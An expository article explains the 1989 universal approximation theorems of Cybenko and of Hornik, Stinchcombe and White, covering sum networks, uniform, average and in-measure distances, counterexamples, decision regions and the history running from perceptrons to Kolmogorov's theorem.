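# The 1989 Universal Approximation Theorems of Cybenko and of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White: What They State and How Their Proofs Differ

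## What question did the 1989 papers answer?

A universal approximation theorem states that, for every function in some wide class, a given family of neural networks contains one that approximates it as closely as desired. The best-known examples are in Cybenko (1989), *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Both papers proved that networks with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. George Cybenko worked in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois. Kurt Hornik was at the Technical University of Vienna, and Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White were at the University of California, San Diego, where White was in the economics department.

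### The network as a formula

The input to the network is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the brightness of n pixels. A *hidden unit* turns this list into one number in two steps. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the *bias*, which gives

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

It then applies a fixed function of one variable, the *activation function* σ. A common choice in the 1980s was the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 on the far left, through 1/2 at t = 0, towards 1 on the far right. Curves of this general shape are called sigmoids.

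The network has N hidden units, each with its own weights and bias but all with the same σ. Its output is a weighted sum of their values:

G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

The output is *linear*, meaning no activation function follows the last addition. A function of this form is a *sum network*. Each hidden unit has n weights, one bias and one output weight αⱼ, so the network has N(n + 2) adjustable numbers. Authors describe such a network as having one, two or three layers, depending on whether they count the input and the output. Counting only hidden layers avoids the confusion, and a sum network has one hidden layer.

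With two inputs, the graph of a hidden unit is a surface over the plane. Since w·x + b is constant along any line perpendicular to w, the surface is a smooth, straight step that rises from height 0 on one side to height 1 on the other. The vector w points uphill, its length sets the steepness, and changing b moves the step sideways. Multiplying both w and b by a large number λ makes the step steeper but leaves the line w·x + b = 0 where it is. In the limit, the unit equals 1 wherever w·x + b > 0 and 0 wherever w·x + b < 0. The set of points where w·x + b > 0 is a *half-space*, the part of space on one side of a flat boundary (a half-plane when n = 2), so each sigmoid unit represents a half-space with a blurred edge.

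Adding units piles these cliffs on top of one another. Take three logistic units with two inputs and output weights of 1:

G(x) = σ(10x₁ − 2) + σ(10x₂ − 2) + σ(12 − 10x₁ − 10x₂).

The three half-planes x₁ > 0.2, x₂ > 0.2 and x₁ + x₂ < 1.2 overlap in a triangle. At (0.5, 0.5), inside the triangle, the units receive 3, 3 and 2, and the output is 0.9526 + 0.9526 + 0.8808, or about 2.786. At (0.9, 0.9), outside it, they receive 7, 7 and −6, and the output is 0.9991 + 0.9991 + 0.0025, or about 2.001. Doubling all the weights and biases inside the units changes the outputs to about 2.977 and 2.000, close to 3 and 2, the numbers of half-planes containing the two points. A cut-off at 2.5 separates the points, and with steep enough units, the region where the output exceeds 2.5 matches the triangle as closely as one likes.

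In this example, the output does not fall to 0 everywhere outside the triangle, because each unit adds its full height everywhere on one side of its line. Subtracting one step from a parallel one leaves a raised strip, but the strip runs across the entire plane. Raising the output only near one point requires other units to cancel the effects elsewhere, and it is not obvious that this can always be done.

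### The perceptron and its limits

Doubts about what such devices can compute go back to the perceptron, a simpler machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In its most basic form, it is a single unit with a hard threshold that outputs 1 if w·x + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so it can only divide the input space along one flat boundary. The textbook example of a function it cannot compute, which Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) use in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, is "exclusive or", which takes two binary inputs and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An output of 0 at (0, 0) requires b < 0. Outputs of 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) require w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0, so the output at (1, 1) is 1 when it should be 0. A network with a hidden layer of two units can compute the function. One unit outputs 1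 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and the other when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. The first output minus the second is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied a richer version. Its input is a picture X, a set of black points in the plane. There is a fixed stock of tests φ₁, φ₂, …, each of which gives 1 or 0 for the picture, and the answer is yes when the weighted evidence exceeds a threshold θ:

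α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ.

If the tests were unlimited, one of them could be the answer itself, and no theory would be possible. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted them, for instance by letting each test depend only on points within a patch of fixed diameter. They proved that no perceptron of this kind can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

The proof uses the same algebra as the exclusive-or problem and needs four figures, each several patch-diameters long. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either its left end or its right end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected. If the machine classifies the first three figures correctly, each change alone must raise the sum of evidence enough to cross the threshold. No test covers both ends, so the two increases add when both changes occur. The sum is then even higher, and the machine wrongly classifies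 the fourth figure as connected.

Hornik and colleagues begin their paper by crediting Minsky and Papert with conclusively showing that the simple perceptron is useless outside "a very narrow and special class" of functions. That is fair for a machine with no hidden layer, or with local tests, but it does not carry over to the sum network, where every hidden unit may depend on all the inputs at once. Minsky and Papert did define a machine of nearly that type, the Gamba perceptron, in which each test is itself a threshold unit with access to every point. But on many-layered machines in general, they offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, which is harsh given those caveats.

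### The state of knowledge in 1988

Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams proposed back-propagation, a method that reduces the error of a network with hidden layers by adjusting its weights step by step. Because the method uses derivatives, smooth sigmoids replaced hard thresholds. Applications multiplied quickly, and Hornik and colleagues asked whether the successes reflected a general capability or only "selective reporting and a fortuitous choice of problems".

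Much of the theoretical discussion was about classification. If an output above some cut-off means "class A" and any other output means "class B", the inputs in class A form the network's *decision region*. The triangle above is an example, and the same method produces any convex polygon (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points), with one unit per side and a cut-off just below the number of sides. A second hidden layer makes other shapes easy to build, because each of its units can mark out one convex piece and the output only has to indicate whether the input lies in at least one of them. Joining pieces in this way produces regions with dents, holes or separate parts. These constructions gave the impression that one hidden layer was enough for convex regions but that all other regions needed two.

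In *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, a paper from a 1987 conference, Huang and Lippmann showed that the impression was wrong. They hand-designed a network with one hidden layer whose decision region consists of two separate patches, and they presented ten other complicated regions. Back-propagation also found the two patches, but only after more than 300,000 training trials. The examples suggested that one hidden layer could produce regions of any shape, but they wrote that they knew of "no general proof".

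A 1965 book by Nils Nilsson already contained a proof that one hidden layer of threshold units can split any M points into any two groups. One chooses a direction along which every point has a different position, separates neighbouring points with at most M − 1 parallel boundaries, and sets the output weights so that the sum switches wherever the group changes. This result covers only a finite set of points and does not control how the network classifies the space between them. Exactly which decision regions one hidden layer can form was, in Cybenko's words, a "long-standing question".

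For functions, as opposed to regions, the most striking theorem was much older than back-propagation. In 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov, building on work with Vladimir Arnold, proved that every continuous function f of n variables on the unit cube has an exact expression in terms of addition and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ gₖ(ψₖ₁(x₁) + ψₖ₂(x₂) + … + ψₖₙ(xₙ)), with k running from 0 to 2n.

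For two variables, the formula has ten inner functions ψ and five outer functions g. The inner functions can be the same for every f, but the outer ones depend on f. The formula looks like a network with two hidden layers, and in 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed it as a foundation for neural networks.

A simplified construction by Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, illustrates how a function of one variable can replace a function of several. Take two inputs, 0.37 and 0.52, and interleave their digits to get 0.3572. Applying a one-variable function to each input and adding the results produces this number. It contains every digit of both inputs, so a single outer function g can recover them and return the value of f there. However, g can be extremely irregular, even if f is just the second coordinate, x₂. For numbers just below 0.4, such as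 0.399999, the second coordinate is 0.999, while for 0.4 itself it is 0, so g jumps from nearly 1 to 0. In Kolmogorov's own version all the functions are continuous, but Schmidt-Hieber notes that the outer functions can still vary wildly when f is smooth, and that the inner ones are rough too.

Researchers disputed whether any of this bears on neural networks. One paper's title called Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant, and another's called it relevant. The objection of Hornik and colleagues seems decisive for the networks people trained in the 1980s. Kolmogorov fixed the number of units and tailored the functions inside them to each target, whereas practitioners fixed one activation function and added units until the fit was good enough.

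Under those terms, a network cannot represent every continuous function exactly. In *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, Funahashi (1989) explains that a finite sum of logistic units is smooth, so it can at best approximate a continuous function with a corner, such as |x₁ − 1/2|.

Several authors had obtained approximation results of this kind by 1988, each with a restriction. Lapedes and Farber (1987) argued in *How Neural Nets Work* that networks with two hidden layers, trained by back-propagation, could accurately approximate a large class of functions. Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion in his 1987 thesis. In a 1988 report, Cybenko proved constructively that two hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous function.

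Bunpei Irie and Sei Miyake had a formula for one hidden layer that reproduces a function exactly, but it is an integral over a continuum of hidden units. It also requires an activation function with finite total area under its graph, which rules out sigmoids because they level off at 1. A. Ronald Gallant and White came closest, with a network of finitely many units that can imitate a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves, but only for one special activation function, the "cosine squasher".

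That left open the case that practitioners cared about most, in which the network uses a fixed, ordinary sigmoid such as the logistic function. Given any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, is there always a finite sum network with one hidden layer that stays within the tolerance of the function at every point of the region? Cybenko proved that there is, as did Hornik, Stinchcombe and White.

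### Dates and priority

Hornik and colleagues circulated their result in 1988 as a discussion paper of the San Diego economics department. The journal *Neural Networks* received their manuscript on 16 September 1988, and *Mathematics of Control, Signals, and Systems* received Cybenko's on 21 October. Cybenko revised his manuscript in February 1989, and *Neural Networks* accepted Hornik and colleagues' paper on 9 March.

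Each paper cites an earlier version of the other. Cybenko lists Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's San Diego preprint among current works on the same question and credits it with the result for sigmoids that never decrease. Hornik and colleagues cite Cybenko's 1988 technical report. They write that he "independently obtained" the result for continuous functions after theirs had first appeared, and they call his very different method elegant.

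Ken-ichi Funahashi, at the ATR laboratories in Osaka, submitted a proof for continuous, increasing sigmoids before either 1989 paper was submitted. He sent it to *Neural Networks* on 6 May 1988 or shortly before, and the journal accepted it on 14 September, two days before receiving the manuscript by Hornik and colleagues. They later added a note in proof saying they regretted having been unaware of Funahashi's work when they revised their paper.

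## What does "arbitrarily close" mean?

A network that stays within a small tolerance of its target at every point of a region is close to the target in *uniform distance*. The uniform distance between two functions f and g on a set K is the largest gap between them over the whole of K:

d(f, g) = max |f(x) − g(x)|, over all x in K.

If the gap approaches an upper limit without reaching it, that limit is the distance, and if the gap grows without bound, the distance is infinite. On [0, 1], the functions x and x² differ by x − x², which is largest at x = 1/2, so their uniform distance is 1/4. On [0, 2], the distance is 2, because the gap is largest at x = 2, where it is |2 − 4|. On a graph, a uniform distance below ε means that the curve of g lies inside a band extending ε above and below the curve of f.

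A class of functions is *dense* in the continuous functions on K if, for every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, the class contains a function whose uniform distance from f is less than ε. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, compares this to how fractions approximate real numbers. No fraction equals √2, but 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 come within 0.015, 0.005 and 0.0003 of it, and for any smaller tolerance, some other fraction is close enough. The 1989 theorems state that sum networks can approximate continuous functions in the same way.

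### The order of the choices

Density means that for every continuous f on K and every ε > 0, there is a sum network G such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K. The network may depend on the target f and the tolerance ε, but the same network must work for every input x. Cybenko points out that the result sets no limit on the number of hidden units or the size of the weights.

The number of units has to be left open because, with hard-threshold units, no fixed number is enough for every target function and tolerance. With one input and N such units, the output is piecewise constant with at most N jumps. To stay within 0.01 of f(x) = x on [0, 1], no constant piece can be longer than 0.02, so the network needs at least 50 pieces and therefore 49 units. The minimum rises to 499 units if the tolerance is reduced to 0.001, or if the target is changed to 10x and the tolerance stays at 0.01.

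The claim depends on the order of these choices. If the number of units were chosen before the target and the tolerance, the claim would be false for threshold units, as the example shows. If the whole network were chosen before the tolerance, a single G would have to be within every positive tolerance of f, which is possible only if G equals f. If x were chosen before the network, the claim would be trivial, because a unit with zero input weights is constant, and a suitable output weight makes the network equal f(x) at that point.

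We also fix the set K before choosing the network. Hornik and colleagues express this by calling a class of functions "uniformly dense on compacta", meaning that it is dense on every closed and bounded set. A function such as x² has good approximations on [−10, 10] and on [−1000, 1000], but they may be different networks.

### Average distance and distance in measure

A looser standard averages the gap instead of taking its maximum. This requires a probability distribution μ that describes how often each input occurs. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, defines a family of such distances, one for each p ≥ 1:

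dₚ(f, g) = (∫ |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ dμ(x))^(1/p).

For p = 1, the L^p distance is the average gap between the network's output and the target function. For p = 2, the most common choice, it is the square root of the mean squared error, which gives large gaps more weight.

Suppose two functions on [0, 1] agree except on an interval of width 0.001, where their difference is a triangular spike of height 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the average gap is the area of the triangle, ½ × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0005. The root-mean-square distance is about 0.018, and the uniform distance is 1. As the spike narrows, the average gap and the root-mean-square distance approach zero, but the uniform distance stays at 1. Sum networks can easily have such spikes, since subtracting a slightly shifted copy of a steep unit from the original gives a narrow bump.

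Trained networks can also have a small average error but a large maximum error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 values of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. They also proved that, for networks built from the activation function max(0, t), the number of samples needed to guarantee a small uniform error grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. The number needed for a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. These results are about finding a network from samples, so they do not contradict a theorem that a good network exists.

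A third standard ignores the size of rare errors altogether. Two functions are close *in measure* if they differ significantly only on a set of small probability. Hornik and colleagues define the distance as the smallest ε (strictly, the lower limit of the values ε) for which the gap exceeds ε with probability less than ε. Making the spike taller hardly affects this distance:

| Difference between the functions on [0, 1] | Uniform distance | Average distance | Distance in measure |
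|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Spike of height 1, width 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | about 0.001 |
| Spike of height 1,000, width 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | about 0.001 |

Uniform closeness implies average closeness, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Average closeness in turn implies closeness in measure, as Forrest shows in *Modes of Convergence*. If the gap is at least a on a set of probability q, that set contributes at least aq to the average. So if the average gap is 0.0005, the gap can be 0.1 or more on at most 0.5% of inputs. Both converses are false. The narrowing spike is a counterexample to the first. A spike whose width is repeatedly halved and whose height is quadrupled each time is a counterexample to the second, because the distance in measure shrinks towards zero while the average gap doubles at each step.

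Uniform distance is thus the most demanding of the three. The main theorems of both 1989 papers use it, which is why the theorems need conditions on the target and on the region. Both papers also contain results for the weaker distances.

### Why the target must be continuous

Hornik uses the following jump as a counterexample. Let f be 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0, and let g be any continuous function. Near 0, g(x) is close to g(0), so the gap between f and g is close to |g(0)| just to the left of 0 and |1 − g(0)| just to the right. These two numbers add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The constant function 1/2 is at a distance of exactly 1/2 from f, so no network with a continuous activation function can approximate f better than that constant does.

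A single hard-threshold unit can reproduce this jump, but with two inputs, threshold units jump only along straight lines. A function that equals 1 inside a circle and 0 outside jumps along the whole circle. A network's finitely many lines meet the circle at only finitely many points. Near any other point of the circle, the network is constant while the function takes both values, so the network again misses by at least 1/2.

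Average distance is a less strict measure. Sutherland approximates the step with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = s. The two functions differ only on that interval, whose probability tends to zero as s shrinks, so the average gap also tends to zero. A steep logistic unit has much the same effect.

### Why the region must be closed and bounded

In ordinary n-dimensional space, a set is *compact* if it is bounded and closed, meaning that it contains all its boundary points. The interval [0, 1] and the unit cube are compact. The whole line is not, because it is unbounded, and neither is (0, 1], because the boundary point 0 is missing.

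On the whole line, sum networks cannot approximate sin x. As x grows, each sigmoidal unit with a positive weight tends to 1, each with a negative weight tends to 0, and each with weight zero is constant. The network's output therefore tends to a constant c, while sin x keeps taking the values 1 and −1. Since c is at least 1 away from one of these values, the uniform distance is at least 1. The zero function is at distance exactly 1, so no network is closer to sin x than the zero function, however many units it has. For eˣ the distance is infinite, because every network is bounded and eˣ is not.

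In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that networks of any depth with tanh activation, a rescaled logistic function, also settle to constants. In an experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 tanh units on values of sin x for x between −5 and 5, leaving out −1 to 1. The network fitted the training points but levelled off beyond them.

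Some functions do have uniform approximations on an unbounded region. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) proved that sum networks with continuous sigmoids can uniformly approximate every continuous function that tends to 0 far from the origin. He calls it a common misconception that all continuous functions can be approximated this way. His result is surprising with two or more inputs, because a single unit is constant along every direction perpendicular to w, so it does not itself tend to 0 far from the origin.

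He also proved that with two or more inputs, for any distance d, some network with two hidden layers is more than d away from every sum network. One example is based on a smoothed version of "and", a function of two inputs that tends to 1 far from the origin in directions where both inputs are positive, and to 0 in directions where at least one is negative. Going outwards in a direction u and in the opposite direction −u, a sigmoidal unit with non-zero weights w tends to 1 one way and 0 the other unless w·u = 0, so its two limits add up to 1. A unit with zero weights is constant. The sum network's two limits therefore have the same total S for all but finitely many pairs of opposite directions.

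For "and", the corresponding total is 1 if both inputs are positive along u, and 0 if one is positive and the other negative. If a network is within E of "and" everywhere, S must be within 2E of both 1 and 0, so E is at least 1/4. Multiplying the target by a large number increases this minimum distance in proportion. On any bounded square, however, sum networks can approximate the same function as closely as desired.

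The domain must be closed as well as bounded. On (0, 1], the function 1/x is continuous but grows without limit near 0, while the output of a logistic network can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its output weights. If that sum is 1,000, the network is off by at least 9,000 at x = 0.0001, where the target is 10,000, and the error keeps growing closer to 0. Some bounded continuous functions on (0, 1] can't be approximated arbitrarily closely either. The function sin(1/x) keeps oscillating between −1 and 1 as x approaches 0, while the output of a continuous network approaches a single value, so the distance between them is at least 1.

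Every continuous function on a compact set is bounded and *uniformly continuous*, which means that for each ε there is a single δ such that moving the input by less than δ, from anywhere in the set, changes the value by less than ε. This rules out both problems near 0. For 1/x on (0, 1], no single δ works. Changing the value by 0.1 takes a move of about 0.09 at x = 1 but only about 0.00001 at x = 0.01. On [0.01, 1], which is compact, a move of 0.00001 changes the value by less than 0.1 everywhere, so a finite number of small steps can stay within 0.1 of the function.

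If closeness in measure is enough, the region can be the whole space. Hornik and colleagues use the fact that any probability distribution on n-dimensional space puts almost all its weight on some compact set. For example, if x follows the standard normal distribution, it lies in [−3, 3] about 99.7% of the time. A network that stays within 0.001 of sin x on that interval is within about 0.003 of sin x in measure on the whole line, whatever the network's values outside the interval.

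### What closeness does not give

Density does not imply that a finite sum can equal a given continuous function exactly, and Cybenko remarks that requiring this is "asking for too much". For example, a finite sum of logistic functions is smooth, so it cannot equal |x|, which has a corner at 0.

Even a smooth target can be out of exact reach. The slope of the logistic function is a bell-shaped curve, σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and two hidden units approximate it:

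(σ(x + h) − σ(x))/h.

With h = 0.01, the uniform distance is less than 0.0005, and with h = 0.0001 it is less than 0.000005, even on the whole line. But the output weights, 1/h and −1/h, grow from ±100 to ±10,000, and they have no finite limit as h approaches 0. No finite logistic sum equals σ′, because at a small distance s from the point iπ in the complex plane, σ′ grows like 1/s², while a finite logistic sum can grow no faster than 1/s.

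A good fit on K also does not restrict the network outside K. Suppose G is very close to its target on [0, 1], and we add the hidden unit 1000σ(100(x − 2)). This unit adds less than 10⁻⁴⁰ to the output on [0, 1], but almost 1,000 beyond x = 2.1. Van Nuland notes that theorems about compact sets do not rule out errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input.

Finally, uniformly close functions can have very different slopes. Adding 0.01 sin(10000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by 100 cos(10000x), which is as large as 100. The areas under the graphs do stay close. If two functions on [0, 1] are within ε of each other, so are their areas. Where slopes matter, as when a robot has to learn smooth movements, a stronger definition of distance also includes the largest gaps between the derivatives. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White studied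 this problem in 1990, and Hornik later proved that sum networks can approximate a function and its derivatives up to any chosen order m, uniformly on compact sets. The target and the activation function must both have continuous derivatives up to that order, and the activation function must be bounded and not constant. The logistic function meets these conditions for every m.

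## What exactly does each paper prove?

Each paper's main theorem is a density statement, and the two differ chiefly in what they require of the activation function. Cybenko calls a function σ of one variable *sigmoidal* if σ(t) tends to 0 as t → −∞ and to 1 as t → +∞. His Theorem 2 concerns the unit cube, the set of inputs whose n coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. If σ is continuous and sigmoidal, then for every continuous function f on the cube and every ε > 0, there is a sum network G such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

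The definition does not require σ to be increasing. For example, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) + exp(−t²) is a logistic curve with a bump added. It equals 1.5 at t = 0, falls to about 0.90 by t = 2 and then rises towards 1. It is continuous and has the required limits, so the theorem applies. Cybenko remarks that practitioners usually choose increasing functions but that his results do not require this.

The restriction to the cube is only a convenience. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the theorem extends to any compact set by rescaling and shifting. If the set K lies in the larger cube where every coordinate is between −M and M, the substitution u = x/(2M) + 1/2, applied to each coordinate, maps that cube onto the unit cube. A hidden unit σ(w·u + b) then becomes a hidden unit in x, with weights w/(2M) and bias b + (w₁ + … + wₙ)/2. If K does not fill the larger cube, f must also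 be extended continuously from K to the rest of the cube. The Tietze extension theorem guarantees such an extension for every continuous function on a closed subset of the cube.

### Decision regions

Theorem 3 deals with classification, where each point of the cube belongs to exactly one of k classes. The set Pⱼ of points in class j must be measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined volume, but it may have holes, ragged edges or infinitely many separate pieces. The *decision function* f takes the value j at every point of Pⱼ. Cybenko proved that for any continuous sigmoidal σ and any ε > 0, there are a sum network G and a set D of volume at least 1 − ε such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in D. If ε is less than 1/2, rounding G(x) to the nearest whole number gives the correct class everywhere in D.

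The decision function f jumps between classes, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it directly. But f is measurable on the cube, so by Lusin's theorem, for any ε > 0, some continuous function h agrees with f except on a set of volume at most ε. Theorem 2 then provides a network within ε of h everywhere, so the network is within ε of f wherever f and h agree.

With one input and two classes that meet at 1/2, h is easy to write down. Let f be 1 to the left of 1/2 and 2 from 1/2 onwards. Let h equal 1 up to 0.495, rise in a straight line to 2 at 0.5, and stay there. Then f and h differ only on an interval of length 0.005. Lusin's theorem guarantees a similar h for any measurable classes, even when the boundary between them is too complicated to draw.

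Theorem 3 limits the total volume of the errors but, as Cybenko points out, "does not guarantee their location", so they need not lie close to a boundary. Suppose there are ten inputs, class 2 is a ball of radius 0.4 in the middle of the cube, and class 1 is everything else. The ball fills less than 0.03% of the cube. For ε = 0.01, a network with the constant output 1 meets the theorem's requirements, although it misclassifies every point of the ball. A smaller ε rules out this network, but the theorem still allows errors deep inside the ball as long as their volume is small enough.

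For a single closed region D, Cybenko gives a variant that does control the location. Let Δ(x, D) be the distance from x to the nearest point of D, and define

f_ε(x) = max{0, (ε − Δ(x, D))/ε}.

This function is 1 on D, falls steadily to 0 as x moves a distance ε away from D, and stays 0 beyond that. It is continuous, so by Theorem 2 some sum network G differs from it by less than 1/2 everywhere. The decision rule assigns x to D if G(x) ≥ 1/2. G(x) is above 1/2 on D, where f_ε is 1, and below 1/2 at distances of ε or more, where f_ε is 0. The rule is therefore correct in both regions, and it can err only by assigning to D points that are outside D but less than ε away.

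In the example, such a network recognises the entire ball. However, the variant does not directly limit the margin's volume relative to the region's. With 100 inputs, a margin of width 0.01 around a ball of radius 0.4 has almost 11 times the ball's volume.

If the classes are disjoint compact sets, a network can classify every point in them correctly. The function that equals j on the j-th set is continuous on their union, because the sets are a positive distance apart. It extends to a continuous function on the cube, and if a network's output differs from the extension by less than 1/2 everywhere, rounding it gives the right class. The two separate patches that Huang and Lippmann produced by hand are an example of this general result.

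Cybenko writes that continuity always forces some incorrect decisions when classes touch. Some output values must be wrong, since a continuous output that goes from near 1 to near 2 must pass through everything in between, but the decisions can still all be correct. For example, a single logistic unit with a cut-off at 1/2 classifies every point correctly when the two classes are the two sides of a flat boundary and the boundary itself belongs to the class above the cut-off.

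### Discontinuous sigmoidal functions

Theorem 2 excludes the hard threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1. Cybenko considers such functions to be of theoretical interest because of their link to the perceptrons of Minsky and Papert. His Theorem 4 covers them with a weaker distance. If σ is sigmoidal, bounded and measurable, then for every integrable function f on the cube and every ε > 0, there is a sum network G with

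∫ |G(x) − f(x)| dx < ε,

where the integral runs over the cube. This is the average distance when all inputs are equally likely. The target no longer has to be continuous, and it may even be unbounded, provided that the integral of |f| is finite.

The theorem has to require boundedness separately because a discontinuous sigmoidal function can be unbounded. A continuous one is always bounded, since it is close to 0 or 1 far from the origin and continuous in between. But consider the function that equals 1/t for 0 < t < 1, 1 for t ≥ 1 and 0 for t ≤ 0. It has the right limits, yet some hidden units that use it have an infinite average value on the cube.

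Cybenko's Theorem 5 extends the result on decision regions to discontinuous sigmoidal functions. It follows from Theorem 4 because functions that are close on average are also close in measure. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's main theorem shows that threshold units can approximate continuous functions uniformly, which Cybenko did not prove.

### Squashing functions, continuous or not

Hornik and colleagues define a *squashing function* as a non-decreasing function σ with values in [0, 1] that tends to 0 at minus infinity and to 1 at plus infinity. Their examples are the threshold, the cosine squasher and the ramp, which is 0 up to t = 0, equals t from 0 to 1, and is 1 after that. The logistic function is also a squashing function. A squashing function may have infinitely many jumps, but because it never decreases, they are at most countable, so it is measurable.

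Their Theorem 2.4 has two parts, both of which hold for every squashing function σ and every number of inputs n:

- For every compact set K, every continuous function f and every ε > 0, there is a sum network whose uniform distance from f on K is less than ε.
- For every probability distribution μ on the inputs, every Borel measurable function g and every ε > 0, there is a sum network whose distance in measure from g is less than ε, so errors larger than ε are rare.

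A function g is *Borel measurable* if, for every number c, the set of inputs where g(x) > c is a Borel set. Borel sets are the sets that can be built from boxes by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Continuous functions are Borel measurable, and so are functions with jumps along lines and curves, as well as limits of sequences of such functions. Hornik and colleagues note that some functions are not Borel measurable but call them pathological.

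Three other theorems lead up to this one. Theorem 2.1 concerns sum-of-products networks, which add up products of hidden units, such as 3σ(w₁·x + b₁)σ(w₂·x + b₂). These networks can uniformly approximate any continuous function on any compact set, provided that σ is continuous and not constant. This allows even σ(t) = t, for which the sum-of-products networks are the polynomials, while sum networks are only linear functions plus a constant. Theorem 2.2 extends the result to measurable targets, with distance in measure, and Theorem 2.3 establishes both results for squashing functions, continuous or not. Theorem 2.4 then extends Theorem 2.3 to sum networks, which have no products. Hornik and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2.4 implies Theorem 2.3, and say that they present the theorems in the order they prove them.

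### What "any Borel measurable function" means

The abstract of "Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators" states that networks with one hidden layer can approximate "any Borel measurable function" to "any desired degree of accuracy", but it doesn't specify a distance. The claim is false for uniform distance. Let g(x) be 1 if x is a rational number between 0 and 1, and 0 if it is irrational. This function is Borel measurable, but every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers, so its uniform distance from any continuous network is at least 1/2, as for the jump in the previous section.

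In measure, the same target g is trivial to approximate if all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The rational numbers have total length zero, so a network with constant output 0 is correct with probability 1. Its distance in measure from g is therefore 0, even though it is wrong at infinitely many points in every interval.

Theorem 2.4 holds "regardless of" μ in the sense that every distribution has a suitable network, but the network may depend on the distribution. If μ puts all its probability on one point x, the distance in measure is the gap between the network and g at x, capped at 1. A single network within ε of g for every distribution, with ε below 1, would therefore be within ε of g at every point, which is uniform approximation.

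Corollary 2.1 states the result more concretely. For every Borel measurable g and every ε > 0, there are a sum network G and a compact set K of probability at least 1 − ε such that |G(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. This extends Cybenko's Theorem 3 from decision functions to all measurable functions, and from volume to any probability distribution. The proof also uses Lusin's theorem, then the Tietze extension theorem. One cannot choose K freely, unlike in the first part of Theorem 2.4. For the function that separates rational from irrational numbers, K could be the irrational numbers left after removing a tiny open interval around each rational number.

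The printed corollary introduces K and the network before "for any ε > 0", which is the wrong order. If one network and one set worked for every ε, the network would equal g on a set of probability 1. This is impossible for logistic units, inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and g(x) = |x − 1/2|. Two continuous functions that agree with probability 1 under this distribution agree on the whole interval, but the network is smooth and g has a corner at 1/2. The proof fixes ε at the start, which gives the correct statement, in which K and the network may depend on ε.

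Corollaries 2.2 and 2.3 apply when some compact set has probability 1, as it does whenever all inputs lie in the unit cube. Sum networks with any squashing function can then approximate, in L^p distance, every function g for which the average of |g|ᵖ is finite. This holds for every finite p ≥ 1 and every distribution μ on the compact set. Cybenko's Theorem 4 covers only p = 1 and uniformly distributed inputs, but it allows activation functions that are not monotone.

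### Exact fits at finitely many points

When only finitely many inputs can occur, a network that is close enough to a function in measure is close to it at every input. If the least likely input has probability 0.01, for example, any set of probability below 0.01 contains none of the inputs. Corollary 2.4 uses this to show that a sum network can come within any ε of any function at every input. Corollary 2.5 applies the result to Boolean functions of n variables, each 0 or 1, by giving all 2ⁿ combinations the same probability.

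Theorem 2.5 is stronger. For any N distinct points x₁, …, x_N and any target values, some sum network with N hidden units takes exactly those values at the points. Hornik and colleagues prove this for squashing functions that actually reach 0 and 1, as the threshold and the ramp do.

The construction starts with one input and puts the points in increasing order. The first hidden unit is constantly 1, and its output weight is the first target value. Each further unit is 0 at all the earlier points and 1 from its own point onwards, and its output weight is the change in the target value from the previous point. Suppose the targets are 2 at x = 0, 5 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 3. With the ramp as σ, the network is

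G(x) = 2σ(1) + 3σ(2x − 1) − 4σ(x − 2).

At x = 0, only the first unit is on, and the output is 2. At x = 1, the second unit adds 3, which gives 5. At x = 3, all three units are on, and the output is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1.

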